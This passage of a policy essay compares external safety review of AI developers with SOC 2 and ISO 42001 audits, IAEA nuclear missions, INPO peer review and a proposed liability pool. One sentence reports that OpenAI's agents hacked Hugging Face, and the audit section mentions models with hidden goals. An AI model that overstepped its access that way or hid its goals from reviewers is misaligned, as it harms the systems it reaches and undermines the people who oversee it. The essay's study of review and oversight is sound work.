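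But losing $1.5 trillion, roughly what press reports say Anthropic is worth, would still be a disaster for its shareholders. Suppose a two-week review costs the company a fifth of its revenue for that period, or about $520 million. The review would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an accident that wiped out the company by about 1 in 2,900. If the delay also let a rival take the lead and cut the company's value by 1%, or $15 billion, the review would have to lower that chance by about one percentage point to pay for itself. So shareholders' interest in review depends heavily on how much they think the company gains by being first.

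Large index funds have another reason to favor caution. A fund that owns shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gains less when one of them beats another, and an accident that damaged the wider economy would hurt its other holdings. The votes on AI proposals give little sign that funds act on this interest, although few of those proposals concerned such accidents.

Anthropic's share sale gives some evidence that investors tolerate review. The company's charter requires directors to weigh the public benefit of AI against profit, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. The shares nevertheless sold for $83, above the company's range of $70 to $78, a month after METR's team started work inside Anthropic. The price might have been higher without these commitments, and the sale doesn't mean that buyers wanted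 the reviewers there.

### How SOC 2 became routine

Business customers have made external security reviews routine for online suppliers, although no law requires them. When a company stores its data with a supplier, a break-in there can expose the company's secrets and its customers' records. Its purchasing or security staff therefore often ask for a SOC 2 report, which gives the results of such a review, before they sign a contract. Banks and hospitals have an additional reason to ask, because regulators expect them to check their suppliers.

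The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced SOC 2 around 2010, as businesses moved their data to the cloud. A supplier describes its system and the controls that protect it, then hires an accounting firm to examine them. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

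For example, a supplier might promise to cancel a departing employee's access within a day. The auditor picks 25 departures from the past year and finds that the supplier was late for two. The report lists both exceptions, and the customer decides whether they matter.

A supplier can legally operate without a report, but it may have to answer a long questionnaire from every customer, and some customers will choose a competitor. Suppose a report costs $50,000 and each questionnaire takes $2,000 of staff time. If the report replaces the questionnaires, it pays for itself after 25 customers, or sooner if it wins a single sale with a profit above $50,000. The report is valuable because many customers can use it, just as many government buyers can use the same FedRAMP authorization.

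The pressure also affects xAI, which advertises a SOC 2 Type 2 report to business customers even though it stayed out of METR's spring pilot. This suggests that a developer indifferent to safety scorecards will still accept an outside examination that helps it sell its products.

The examination can show that a developer controls who has access to customers' data, but not whether its model gives false answers, helps an attacker or has hidden goals. The developer decides which systems to include, so a report on a chatbot service may leave out the computers used to train the next model. Even for the systems it covers, a favorable report doesn't prove that a skilled hacker couldn't get in. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and usually shares the full report only with customers who promise to keep it confidential.

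### ISO/IEC 42001 and buyers' questionnaires

The closest equivalent for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, published in December 2023. Amazon's cloud business obtained certification for several AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic obtained its certification in January 2025. Google and Microsoft have also had some of their services certified. Anthropic's certificate came from Schellman, the firm whose chief executive criticized the White House Accord.

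An accredited auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI, assessed its risks and its effects on people and society, and corrected problems it found. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The company chooses which parts of its business to certify and how much risk it will accept.

The standard goes further than SOC 2, since a company can include catastrophic dangers in its assessment. But it doesn't limit how much risk is acceptable or require the auditor to test a model. A developer could judge that its model adds little to the risk of a biological attack, document its reasons, put someone in charge of reviewing them and pass the audit. The auditor would check that the company followed a process, but not whether its conclusion was right.

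Large AI suppliers obtained certification quickly, presumably because they expected customers to value it. SOC 2 became hard to avoid because suppliers lost sales without it, but there is less evidence of that happening with this certification. Many buyers also send questionnaires about AI, asking, for instance, whether the supplier trains models on the buyer's data or tests for bias. The supplier answers these itself, so they lead to external review only if the buyer asks for outside evidence.

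Anthropic tells investors that a large share of its revenue comes from a limited number of customers and sales channels. Amazon and Google, which resell Claude through their cloud services, may therefore have more influence through their commercial contracts than through their nonvoting shares. Customers could use their contracts to require a recent external review of every new model, including its internal use before release, and a list of what the developer refused to show the reviewer.

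Most customers have little reason to insist on external safety review, because they would bear little of the damage from a catastrophe. Banking regulators could give banks a stronger reason by expecting them to ask AI developers about such reviews, as regulators already expect banks to check their suppliers' security.

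## Why states invite nuclear safety missions

Governments also accept outside safety reviews that they could refuse. Each country is responsible for the safety of its own nuclear power plants, and foreign experts can examine how it runs and regulates them only at its invitation. (International inspections to check that nuclear material isn't being used for weapons are covered by separate agreements.) Dozens of countries have invited safety reviewers since the 1980s, many repeatedly, under pressures that AI developers mostly don't face.

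### The two main missions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization, writes safety standards for nuclear power and sends teams to compare a country's practices with those standards. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) examines how a power plant is run. An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission examines a country's nuclear safety laws and its regulator. The table draws on the IAEA's brochure *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* and its web page *IRRS home*.

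| | OSART | IRRS |
|---|---|---|
| Who invites it | The government, 18 to 24 months ahead | The government, two to three years ahead |
| Team | Two leaders from the IAEA and up to 16 outside experts | Usually 12 to 21 experts, drawn from IAEA staff and other countries' regulators |
| Length of visit | Three weeks | 9 to 15 days |
| Publication | Restricted for 90 days, then open unless the country objects | The country decides, and the IAEA encourages it to publish |
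| Follow-up | After about 18 months, a few experts spend a week checking progress on each finding | After two to four years, a team checks progress on the findings |

The IAEA and the plant agree on the scope of an OSART mission about a year ahead. The plant, its owner or the regulator normally pays. The plant assesses itself and sends the team a package of documents. Once on site, the experts interview staff and read more documents, but they generally spend over half of the review watching people work. An expert might watch a crew replace a valve and compare the crew's work with the written procedure.

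The team then agrees on its findings. A recommendation identifies something the plant should improve to meet the IAEA's standards, a suggestion identifies an optional improvement, and a "good practice" is something other plants could copy. The plant and the regulator can comment on the report before the IAEA completes it.

Before an IRRS mission, the country usually spends more than nine months assessing itself. The visiting regulators then interview officials and go to some of the sites the host regulates. Even rival powers accept each other's experts. A 24-member team on a 12-day mission to China included regulators from the United States and Russia, according to *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* in *Nuclear Engineering International*.

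By the end of 2024 the IAEA had carried out 227 OSART missions and 167 follow-up visits, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). It had also completed 149 IRRS missions since that service began in 2006. Governments had requested more than 21 further IRRS missions for 2025 and 2026.

These totals are small, given that 415 reactors are operating worldwide. The IAEA conducts six to eight OSART missions a year, so it would need about 20 years to visit each plant once, even if every plant had three reactors. Countries also differ in how often they invite a team. By May 2022, France had hosted 34 OSART missions, the United States nine and India one.

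### What presses a government to invite a team

A government can gain from a mission even if nobody pressures it to invite one. Plant managers learn from colleagues abroad. A regulator that wants more staff or independence can show its ministers an international team's recommendation, and IRRS teams often recommend both.

The broadest outside pressure comes from the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Under this treaty, each member government submits a report on its nuclear safety about every three years. Other governments send it written questions, and they all meet in Vienna to discuss the answers. The reports should explain what the country has done about the findings of earlier peer review missions, so a government that ignored a mission can expect questions about it.

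The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) records that 87 of the treaty's 98 members attended the April 2026 meeting. Governments asked 5,481 written questions and answered all but 79. Thirteen members sent no national report, but none of them has a nuclear power plant. Iran has one and isn't a member, but it hosted an OSART mission in 2018.

This process gives nobody access to a plant, and the treaty has no penalty for a poor answer. Each group of countries also decides by consensus what to write about a member, so the member has a chance to soften the wording. The pressure comes mainly from repeated meetings. The next is already set for April 2029, and many of the same officials will probably attend.

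Neighboring countries have a stronger motive, because radioactive material from an accident can cross a border within hours. Their influence depends on having something to offer or withhold, as the cases of Temelín and Astravets show.

Lenders and reactor suppliers can press a country building its first nuclear plant to invite a safety mission, since the country needs their money, fuel and expertise. A bank that expects repayment over several decades has reason to want an outside check before the plant starts, and a supplier knows that an accident at one of its reactors would hurt sales of its others. The IAEA offers an early OSART mission for this stage, ideally three to six months before the first fuel is loaded. The United Arab Emirates hosted one in 2017, though a wish to reassure the public and its neighbors may explain that just as well as a lender's demand would. The pressure disappears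 if the lender doesn't care about review or prefers to handle safety privately with the country.

The European Union can set conditions for membership. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria had to promise to close several old Soviet-designed reactors before they could join, a much bigger commitment than hosting a review.

Existing EU members have a legal duty to invite reviewers. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) applies to every licensed civilian nuclear installation. According to the European Parliament's summary, each member must assess its safety framework and regulator at least once every ten years and invite an international peer review of both. The directive strengthened a 2009 directive that contained a similar duty. A government that never invited a review could be taken to the EU's Court of Justice.

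The duty to invite a review covers the national framework and the regulator, so an IRRS mission can satisfy it. It doesn't oblige a government to invite an OSART team to any particular plant. *The Nuclear Safety Framework in the European Union after Fukushima* (2014) links the EU's cautious approach to disagreement among its members, some of which firmly support nuclear energy while others oppose it. Peer review lets member states examine one another without giving the EU control over safety.

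EU members hold these reviews and follow up on the findings. Belgium, for example, hosted an IRRS mission in 2023 and a follow-up in 2026 (Dalton, 2026, *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*). But the UK completed its follow-up in 2024, after it had left the EU and was no longer bound by the directive. A legal duty may therefore help establish a habit that continues after the duty ends.

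### Austria and Temelín

The Czech Republic's Temelín plant has two Soviet-designed reactors and is 60 kilometers from Austria. Austrians voted against nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, and Austrian protesters blocked border crossings when Temelín's first reactor started up in October 2000.

Austria had no say over a Czech operating license, but the Czech Republic wanted to join the EU. Accession talks are divided into subjects called "chapters", and every existing member has to agree before a chapter can close. Agence Europe's *Vienna and Prague settle dispute over Temelin* (2001) reports that Austria blocked the energy chapter.

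In December 2000 the Czech and Austrian governments reached an agreement at Melk, in Austria. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Attempt to control Temelin rejected*, the Czech Republic would involve Austria in reviewing certain safety issues and assess the plant's environmental impact with Austrian input, and in return Austria would prevent further border blockades.

The safety review brought together experts from both countries and the European Commission. They chose five issues to discuss at a meeting in Vienna in February 2001, then spent two days in Prague and at the plant in March, where the Czech side gave detailed presentations (OTS, *Expert mission in Prague and Temelin*, 2001). The Commission later reported that the talks had narrowed the differences in how the parties understood ten major issues, all of which needed further review. Although the parties didn't agree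 on everything, the Commission considered this part of the Melk agreement fulfilled because its purpose had been to help the governments talk to each other. A separate EU working party on nuclear safety also made recommendations about Temelín that year.

Austria kept its veto until November 29, 2001, when it agreed to let the energy chapter close in exchange for seven safety demands (Nuclear Engineering International's *At last an agreement on Temelin*). The agreement covers safety issues, a hotline, an early warning system and the environmental assessment (FAOLEX's *Agreement between Austria and the Czech Republic*). Austria wanted the monitoring arrangements in a formal protocol to the Czech accession treaty, which would have made them easier to enforce. The EU refused, and the treaty contains only a joint declaration that both countries intend to keep their agreements.

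Austria's pressure gave it regular information and a right to be heard, though it didn't stop the plant. In the same weeks as the final deal, the Czech regulator let Temelín raise its output from 75% to 90% of full power. Austria's gains outlasted its veto, which ended when the Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004. A joint parliamentary commission later examined whether the two sides had kept the agreements. When it finished in 2008, the two countries still disagreed about nuclear energy but accepted that neighbors have a legitimate interest in each other's nuclear safety (Government of the Czech Republic, *Parliamentary commission Temelin declares its mission completed*, 2008). Officials from both countries meet annually to discuss nuclear safety, according to the *List of Bilateral Cooperation with Neighbouring Countries* on the website of SÚJB, the Czech regulator.

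It is harder to show that the reactors became safer. The plant was still in its start-up tests, so the Czech regulator and operator would have corrected some faults anyway.

### Lithuania, the EU and Astravets

Belarus built its first nuclear plant at Astravets, less than 50 kilometers from Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. Russia supplied the reactors and lent Belarus most of the money, so Belarus didn't have to satisfy a Western bank. It wasn't trying to join the EU either, so Lithuania didn't have the kind of veto that Austria had used.

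Lithuania had some influence through trade. In 2017 it passed a law to keep electricity from Belarus's nuclear plant out of its market, and it urged other countries to do the same. Belarus also wanted to convince foreigners that the plant was safe. It agreed to a "stress test", the reassessment that EU countries had carried out on their own plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. The test assesses how much margin a plant has against extreme events such as earthquakes and floods, and what would happen if it lost electric power or cooling.

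In October 2017 Belarus gave the EU its own report on the plant. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together the national regulators of EU countries, then organized a peer review. ONR's *CNI leads ENSREG stress test peer review* (2018) describes a team of 17 experts, led by the UK's chief nuclear inspector, that visited the site in March 2018. On July 3 the team presented its recommendations at a public meeting, where environmental groups asked challenging questions.

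The team's verdict was "overall positive", with recommendations for improvement. Nuclear Engineering International's *Review finds Belarus NPP complies with EU stress tests* adds that the reviewers praised Belarus for taking part voluntarily. But they didn't consider whether a nuclear plant belonged so close to Vilnius, a central part of Lithuania's complaint (RFE/RL's *Planned Belarusian nuclear plant passes stress test, Lithuania still worried*). A stress test assesses how a plant would cope at its existing site.

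The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020, before the EU had checked whether Belarus had acted on the recommendations. Experts returned in February 2021 to examine the seven most urgent issues, according to the European Commission's *ENSREG approves the preliminary report on the Astravets nuclear power plant* (2021). By November 2021, Belarus had carried out 17 of the 22 recommendations and had plans for the rest, as Nuclear Engineering International's *ENSREG sees significant progress at Belarus nuclear plant* reports.

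The EU could not delay the plant's opening, but the review gave outsiders a public list of faults and a way to count repairs. In this respect it achieved more than the Temelín talks, even though Lithuania had less power over Belarus than Austria had over the Czech Republic. One reason is that EU countries had already used ENSREG's method on themselves. Belarus could accept it without appearing to submit to rules Lithuania had written for it, and Lithuania couldn't easily dismiss a test its allies had passed.

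The European Commission said in 2021 that it would follow up on the remaining recommendations (*The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group peer review of Belarus national action*). Relations between the EU and Belarus deteriorated after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but both Belarus and Lithuania attended the nuclear safety convention's 2026 meeting. By then, Belarus was one of only 12 members that had published their national reports on the IAEA's website. Lithuania can keep asking Belarus questions at these meetings as long as both countries remain members.

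### The attempt to make missions compulsory

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 gave supporters of compulsory missions their best opportunity. At an IAEA ministerial conference that June, participants suggested making OSART and IRRS missions mandatory for every country that operates or is building nuclear plants, and publishing the results. They also discussed a mechanism for choosing which plants to review, since a government that decides for itself can send the experts to its best plant.

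Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed mandatory reviews and inspections of 10% of the world's plants within three years. Diplomats said these proposals were weakened mostly because of American pressure, according to Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reported that the third draft of the plan, at the end of August, only encouraged countries with nuclear plants to host missions.

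In September 2011, IAEA members endorsed an action plan that covered 12 areas, including peer review, and let each government decide whether to invite a mission. The United States, India, China and Pakistan had all opposed compulsory outside inspections and stressed that safety was a national responsibility. Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark were among the countries that wanted stricter measures (Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*). The Swiss called the plan a considerable step backwards from what many countries had wanted in June.

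Some of the countries that opposed compulsory missions still hosted them voluntarily. By 2022, China had hosted 13 OSART missions, the United States nine and Pakistan six. India hosted its only one in 2012, the year after it helped defeat the proposal. Governments asked for OSART missions more often after Fukushima, according to the IAEA. The opponents that hosted missions apparently objected more to losing the choice than to the visits.

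Iran's delegation made the same argument in September 2026, when it told the IAEA's board that responsibility for nuclear safety rests "exclusively with each State" (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026).

### Whether the missions make plants safer

The IAEA's best evidence that plants act on its advice comes from the 93 follow-up visits it analyzed between 2001 and 2018. Plants had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, over 97% of the original findings, which is a high rate for voluntary advice. Plant managers also have a deadline, because they know the experts will return in about 18 months.

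A regulator's results can depend on other parts of government. In 2019 an IRRS team made 24 recommendations to the UK, seven of which concerned its nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). By 2024 the UK had done enough to close 19 of the 24, including all seven that concerned ONR (ONR's *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024)). The five still open must therefore have concerned other bodies, which ONR can't direct.

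These figures show that hosts act on advice, but not how much the advice reduces the chance of an accident. The 97% includes work still in progress, and the IAEA is judging its own program. A plant can also resolve many small findings while everyone overlooks a large danger. In 2007 Japan hosted an IRRS mission, which advised it to clarify the roles of its two main nuclear safety bodies. Four years later, the Fukushima accident exposed serious weaknesses in Japanese regulation.

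Severe accidents are too rare to show whether missions reduce risk. If each reactor averaged one severe accident in 20,000 years of operation, the world's 415 reactors would have one about every 48 years. If missions halved the risk, the average gap would grow to 96 years, and researchers would need centuries of data to be confident of the difference.

Researchers could instead count smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns, before and after a mission. But staff may learn from the mission to notice and report more problems, so a plant that became safer could look worse. Comparing visited plants with unvisited ones is also unreliable, because managers who welcome foreign experts may already have been more careful. A fair test would require sending missions to randomly chosen plants, which would take the choice away from governments, and they rejected even a milder loss of control in 2011.

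### Why the comparison with AI is limited

A government that invites a nuclear safety mission already licenses the plant's operator. The plant helps decide the scope of an OSART visit, but its regulator reads the report and can order repairs or shut the plant down. AI developers usually invite reviewers themselves. If Anthropic or OpenAI disregards METR's findings, it doesn't risk losing a license, because it doesn't need one to train or sell a model in the United States.

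Legislation could remove this difference. A government that licensed frontier developers could invite a review team on their behalf and make the license depend on fixing what the team found. The EU already has part of this power, since its AI Office can demand access to a model and restrict its sale. Illinois's audit law requires developers to have a review but lets them choose the reviewer.

Countries also expect to deal with each other for decades, and they take turns as host and reviewer. An OSART team can include up to three observers from plants that plan to host a mission later. AI developers owe one another nothing similar. An engineer from OpenAI who spent three weeks inside Anthropic could learn secrets worth billions of dollars, whereas a Spanish nuclear plant and a Chinese one have little reason to hide their maintenance methods from each other. (Nuclear operators also review one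 another through their own associations, INPO in the United States and WANO worldwide.)

A law could require every developer to answer written questions from the other developers' reviewers on a fixed schedule, much as governments do in Vienna. This would give developers the repeated contact that makes the nuclear convention work. They would still compete with each other, so the people with the deepest access would still have to come from outside the industry.

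The hardest difference between nuclear power and AI to remove is that most foreign governments have little leverage over AI developers. An AI model in California can cause harm in Austria, just as a reactor across the border can, but Austria alone buys too little from an American developer to threaten it much. The EU can press developers because they want to sell to its whole market. The UK's institute has obtained access to American models mainly by offering useful tests. Most countries have neither a market that large nor the ability to offer such tests.

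Smaller countries could combine their markets, as EU members have, and set common conditions for selling frontier models. To reach developers that don't need those markets, they would need a treaty with the developers' home governments. Most leading developers are in the United States or China. Both countries opposed compulsory nuclear missions, but they belong to the nuclear safety convention and have voluntarily invited reviewers. They would probably accept a duty to report on how they supervise developers and to answer other governments' questions long before they gave foreign inspectors a right to enter.

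The nuclear timetable would also need to change. A government requests an OSART mission 18 to 24 months in advance, and the follow-up comes about as long after the mission. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. International missions would be better suited to examining regulators and the safety practices of companies, which change more slowly, while reviewers closer to the company could test each new model.

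## Why nuclear plant operators accept review by their peers

Private companies in the nuclear industry also consent to outside review. No law requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it and admits INPO teams about every two years. Utilities set up INPO in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission had told the industry to police its own standards, in addition to meeting stricter federal rules.

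### How INPO reviews a plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Each plant has a full review about every four years, usually by 18 to 25 people. Between full reviews, the plant has a visit from a team whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. Plants also send INPO monthly data, which its staff check for early signs of decline.

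The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, describes a typical inspection at the time as taking five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team watched people work and put control room crews through simulated emergencies.

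At the end of a review, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) tells the utility's chief executive what it found and scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the report confidential because it believes employees speak frankly only if outsiders can't use their words against the plant.

Chief executives learn one another's scores at their annual meeting with INPO, where its president has shown each utility's latest ratings by name. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on the industry after Three Mile Island, Rees calls this kind of influence "communal pressure". An executive can dismiss a stranger's criticism more easily than explain a poor rating to peers whose plants scored better.

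INPO spends about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues, and has about 375 staff, including those on loan. It expected utilities to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. In an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), NRC chair Ho Nieh called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

### Why utilities comply

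A utility can lose its investment because of an accident at another company's plant. The Fukushima accident stalled an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to close its reactors. Running its own plants carefully doesn't protect a utility from this, so it has a reason to want every other operator inspected and to accept inspection in return. The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared danger.

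Operators also share the cost of a large accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, each large plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute, whoever was at fault. They owe up to about $165.9 million per reactor ($158.026 million plus a 5% surcharge), paid in yearly installments. Together with the first $500 million, that makes $16.263 billion available for a single accident.

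A company with ten reactors could therefore owe $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant, but this liability is probably not the main reason it accepts INPO's reviews. If each reactor averaged one severe accident in 20,000 years, the country would have one about every 210 years, and the company's expected share would be about $7.9 million a year. Its INPO dues would be around $11.6 million a year if members split the budget evenly by reactor. Even if INPO prevented every accident, the savings on the shared bill wouldn't cover the dues. The company would lose much more if its ten working reactors were shut down. The timing also suggests that sharing accident costs wasn't enough, since Congress created the shared payment in 1975 and utilities didn't create INPO until after the accident at Three Mile Island. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that only this accident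 made them notice that they were insuring one another.

Insurance for the plants themselves adds more direct pressure. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site to stabilize and clean up a damaged reactor. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, "essentially underwrites the entire" US market for nuclear property insurance, according to a rating agency quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). NEIL reads INPO's evaluations, and INPO says the results affect members' premiums. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This is plausible but untested, because no licensed operator has ever left INPO.

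NEIL's members have a second reason to want one another inspected. Captive International (2019) reported that NEIL can charge each member up to ten times that member's annual premium after heavy losses, but had never done so.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reinforces peer review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). If INPO finds a violation that a utility hasn't reported, it makes sure the NRC is told. The NRC also accepts training programs accredited through INPO as meeting its own rules, which spares utilities some federal inspection. If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive first contacts the member's chief executive. INPO can then go to the member's board, and finally it can suspend the membership. Suspension would alarm the member's insurer and the NRC, which gives members a reason beyond embarrassment to comply.

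The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing works only as a supplement to government. One of its examples was a voluntary program that, starting in 2004, let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Utilities also earn money by following INPO's advice. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A plant that avoids such shutdowns is usually safer and more profitable. An AI developer can't count on safety increasing its profits, because a model with a dangerous ability may sell very well.

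### INPO's warnings at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, in Pennsylvania, had a failing score from INPO more than a year before it was shut down. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board on January 11, 1988. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 INPO found that the plant was getting worse and told the company's two top executives. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", then sent another letter because management had been so defensive. He also raised a mishandled control rod with the two executives in Philadelphia. In late 1986 the plant's score improved from 5 to 4.

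On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blames plant and corporate managers for failing to find and correct the problem. Employees and contractors later described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

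INPO had seen the poor supervision but missed the sleeping. Six General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired in late 1986 to work alongside the crews and make them more professional, caught it and went to the NRC after complaints to management achieved nothing. This is good evidence for embedded reviewers, since people who work every shift can see things that a visiting team won't. It also shows why embedded reviewers need to be able to report problems to someone outside the company.

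INPO's warnings had gone to the executives whose management was the problem. The insurer, NEIL, probably knew too, because Philadelphia Electric had told INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL every evaluation, as its insurance required. Yet the plant ran for almost 15 months after INPO delivered the failing score.

The company resisted INPO even after the shutdown. At a meeting in October 1987, its chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was listing problems when the company had just reorganized. In December, the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts, and three days later an INPO manager read a seven-inch stack of interview records.

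INPO had more influence once the NRC had acted. Pate's letter called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to give copies to the NRC, NEIL and the plant's co-owners. Austin resigned on February 3, 1988, after the criticism became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). That August the NRC imposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest up to then (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988)). The NRC let the plant restart only in April 1989, after the company said it had made radical changes (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). Two years without selling power must have cost the company far more than the fine.

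The case shows a risk in the NRC's current plans for fewer federal inspections, which Nieh has defended by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC inspects less because peer review works, a utility that ignores its peers will have less to fear.

### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

For years, INPO's regular visits and the NRC's own inspections missed dangerous corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than 15 centimeters of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimeter thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water.

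Pressure on the company to fix reported problems couldn't help with a hole that reviewers hadn't found. Reviewers from other plants know the work well, but they may also overlook the same problems as the rest of the industry. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for this kind of leak and corrosion.

### Reviews worldwide

Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. It covers almost all the world's commercial reactors and, much like INPO, sends teams to review plants and keeps their reports confidential. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta center, and its full reviews of American plants count as WANO reviews. Unlike the IAEA's missions, WANO's reviews don't need a government's invitation.

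WANO has weaker sanctions because it has no equivalent of the NRC or NEIL that covers all its members. A national regulator may take WANO's findings seriously or never see them. Foreign utilities in WANO's Atlanta group follow INPO's rules for dealing with poor performers voluntarily.

Before Fukushima, WANO focused on how people ran plants and much less on whether a plant's design could withstand an event such as a large tsunami. Afterward, its members agreed to a full review every four years instead of about every six, and added subjects such as design and severe accidents. INPO is now helping WANO monitor plants between visits, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). These reforms gave WANO no new power over an operator that ignores its reviews.

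Peer review has survived a serious political conflict. Several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow center to its Paris center because of Russia's war in Ukraine, but they stayed in the association.

### Reactor startups and AI developers

For most of INPO's history, utilities sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by state regulators, so they did not lose business by telling another utility how to maintain a pump. Some utilities now compete, but INPO forbids members from using what they learn through it for competitive advantage.

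New reactor companies are more like AI developers than established plant operators are. Many come from Silicon Valley, compete for the same investors and have designs to protect. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements so that such companies will talk to it. Most have never built a reactor, and they may join once they need insurance and trained operators. Oklo, which Sam Altman supports, already hopes to join.

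AI developers have even more to hide from one another than nuclear plant operators do, and an accident at one developer less obviously harms the others. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the White House asked for voluntary promises, and Anthropic's sales kept growing. A rival's accident might even be good for business, because customers who lose confidence in one developer can switch to another. A worse accident could hurt the whole industry, as Three Mile Island hurt nuclear utilities.

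Competitors can still put pressure on each other. Chemical companies launched a joint safety program called Responsible Care in 1985, after the disaster at Bhopal in India. The oil spill commission cites research finding that executives of leading firms pressed laggards at industry meetings to follow the program's code. But it is much easier to press a rival to follow a code than to persuade it to let your engineers inspect its plant.

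### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI developers have to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance and supports safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the Forum doesn't inspect or grade them.

The Forum could fairly easily take on some of INPO's work, such as writing common standards, collecting incident reports and circulating the lessons. INPO removes the plant's name before circulating them, but this would protect a developer much less, because the Forum has only six members and the others could often guess whose model it was.

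Grading would be harder for the Forum, because INPO can risk offending one of its 22 members, while the Forum might lose a sixth of its funding if it offended one. The executives who saw a bad grade would also be best placed to profit from it. The Forum would do better to hire permanent inspectors or send in an organization such as METR, and to show rivals only the grade. It would also need an insurer or regulator that acted on a bad grade. Otherwise a developer could respond as Philadelphia Electric did, and xAI, which wasn't among the six members, could stay out.

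### A shared liability pool

A pool like the one under the Price-Anderson Act would give developers a financial reason to want their rivals reviewed. Suppose seven developers each had to pay up to $2 billion toward a catastrophe that any of them caused, and each had a 0.5% chance a year of causing one. A developer would expect to pay $60 million a year for its six rivals' accidents. If deep reviews halved the risk, the developer would save $30 million a year, several times what such a review costs. This incentive is much stronger than the ten-reactor utility's because the assumed chance of an accident is much higher.

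The most careful developer would have the least reason to join a liability pool voluntarily, since it would mostly be paying for others' mistakes. Congress would have to make the pool compulsory, as it did for reactors, and decide when a developer owes money for what someone else did with its model. The Price-Anderson Act avoids most of that dispute by making the plant's operator pay without proof of fault, but a reactor accident has an obvious location, while a cyberattack may involve several companies' models.

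In return, nuclear operators got a limit on their liability, which is now $16.263 billion. If damage exceeds that limit, Congress decides whether to provide more money. AI developers would probably ask for a similar limit, which would leave the public exposed to the largest disasters. Because the nuclear pool did not lead to a body like INPO in its first four years, Congress would be wise to write the reviews into the same law.
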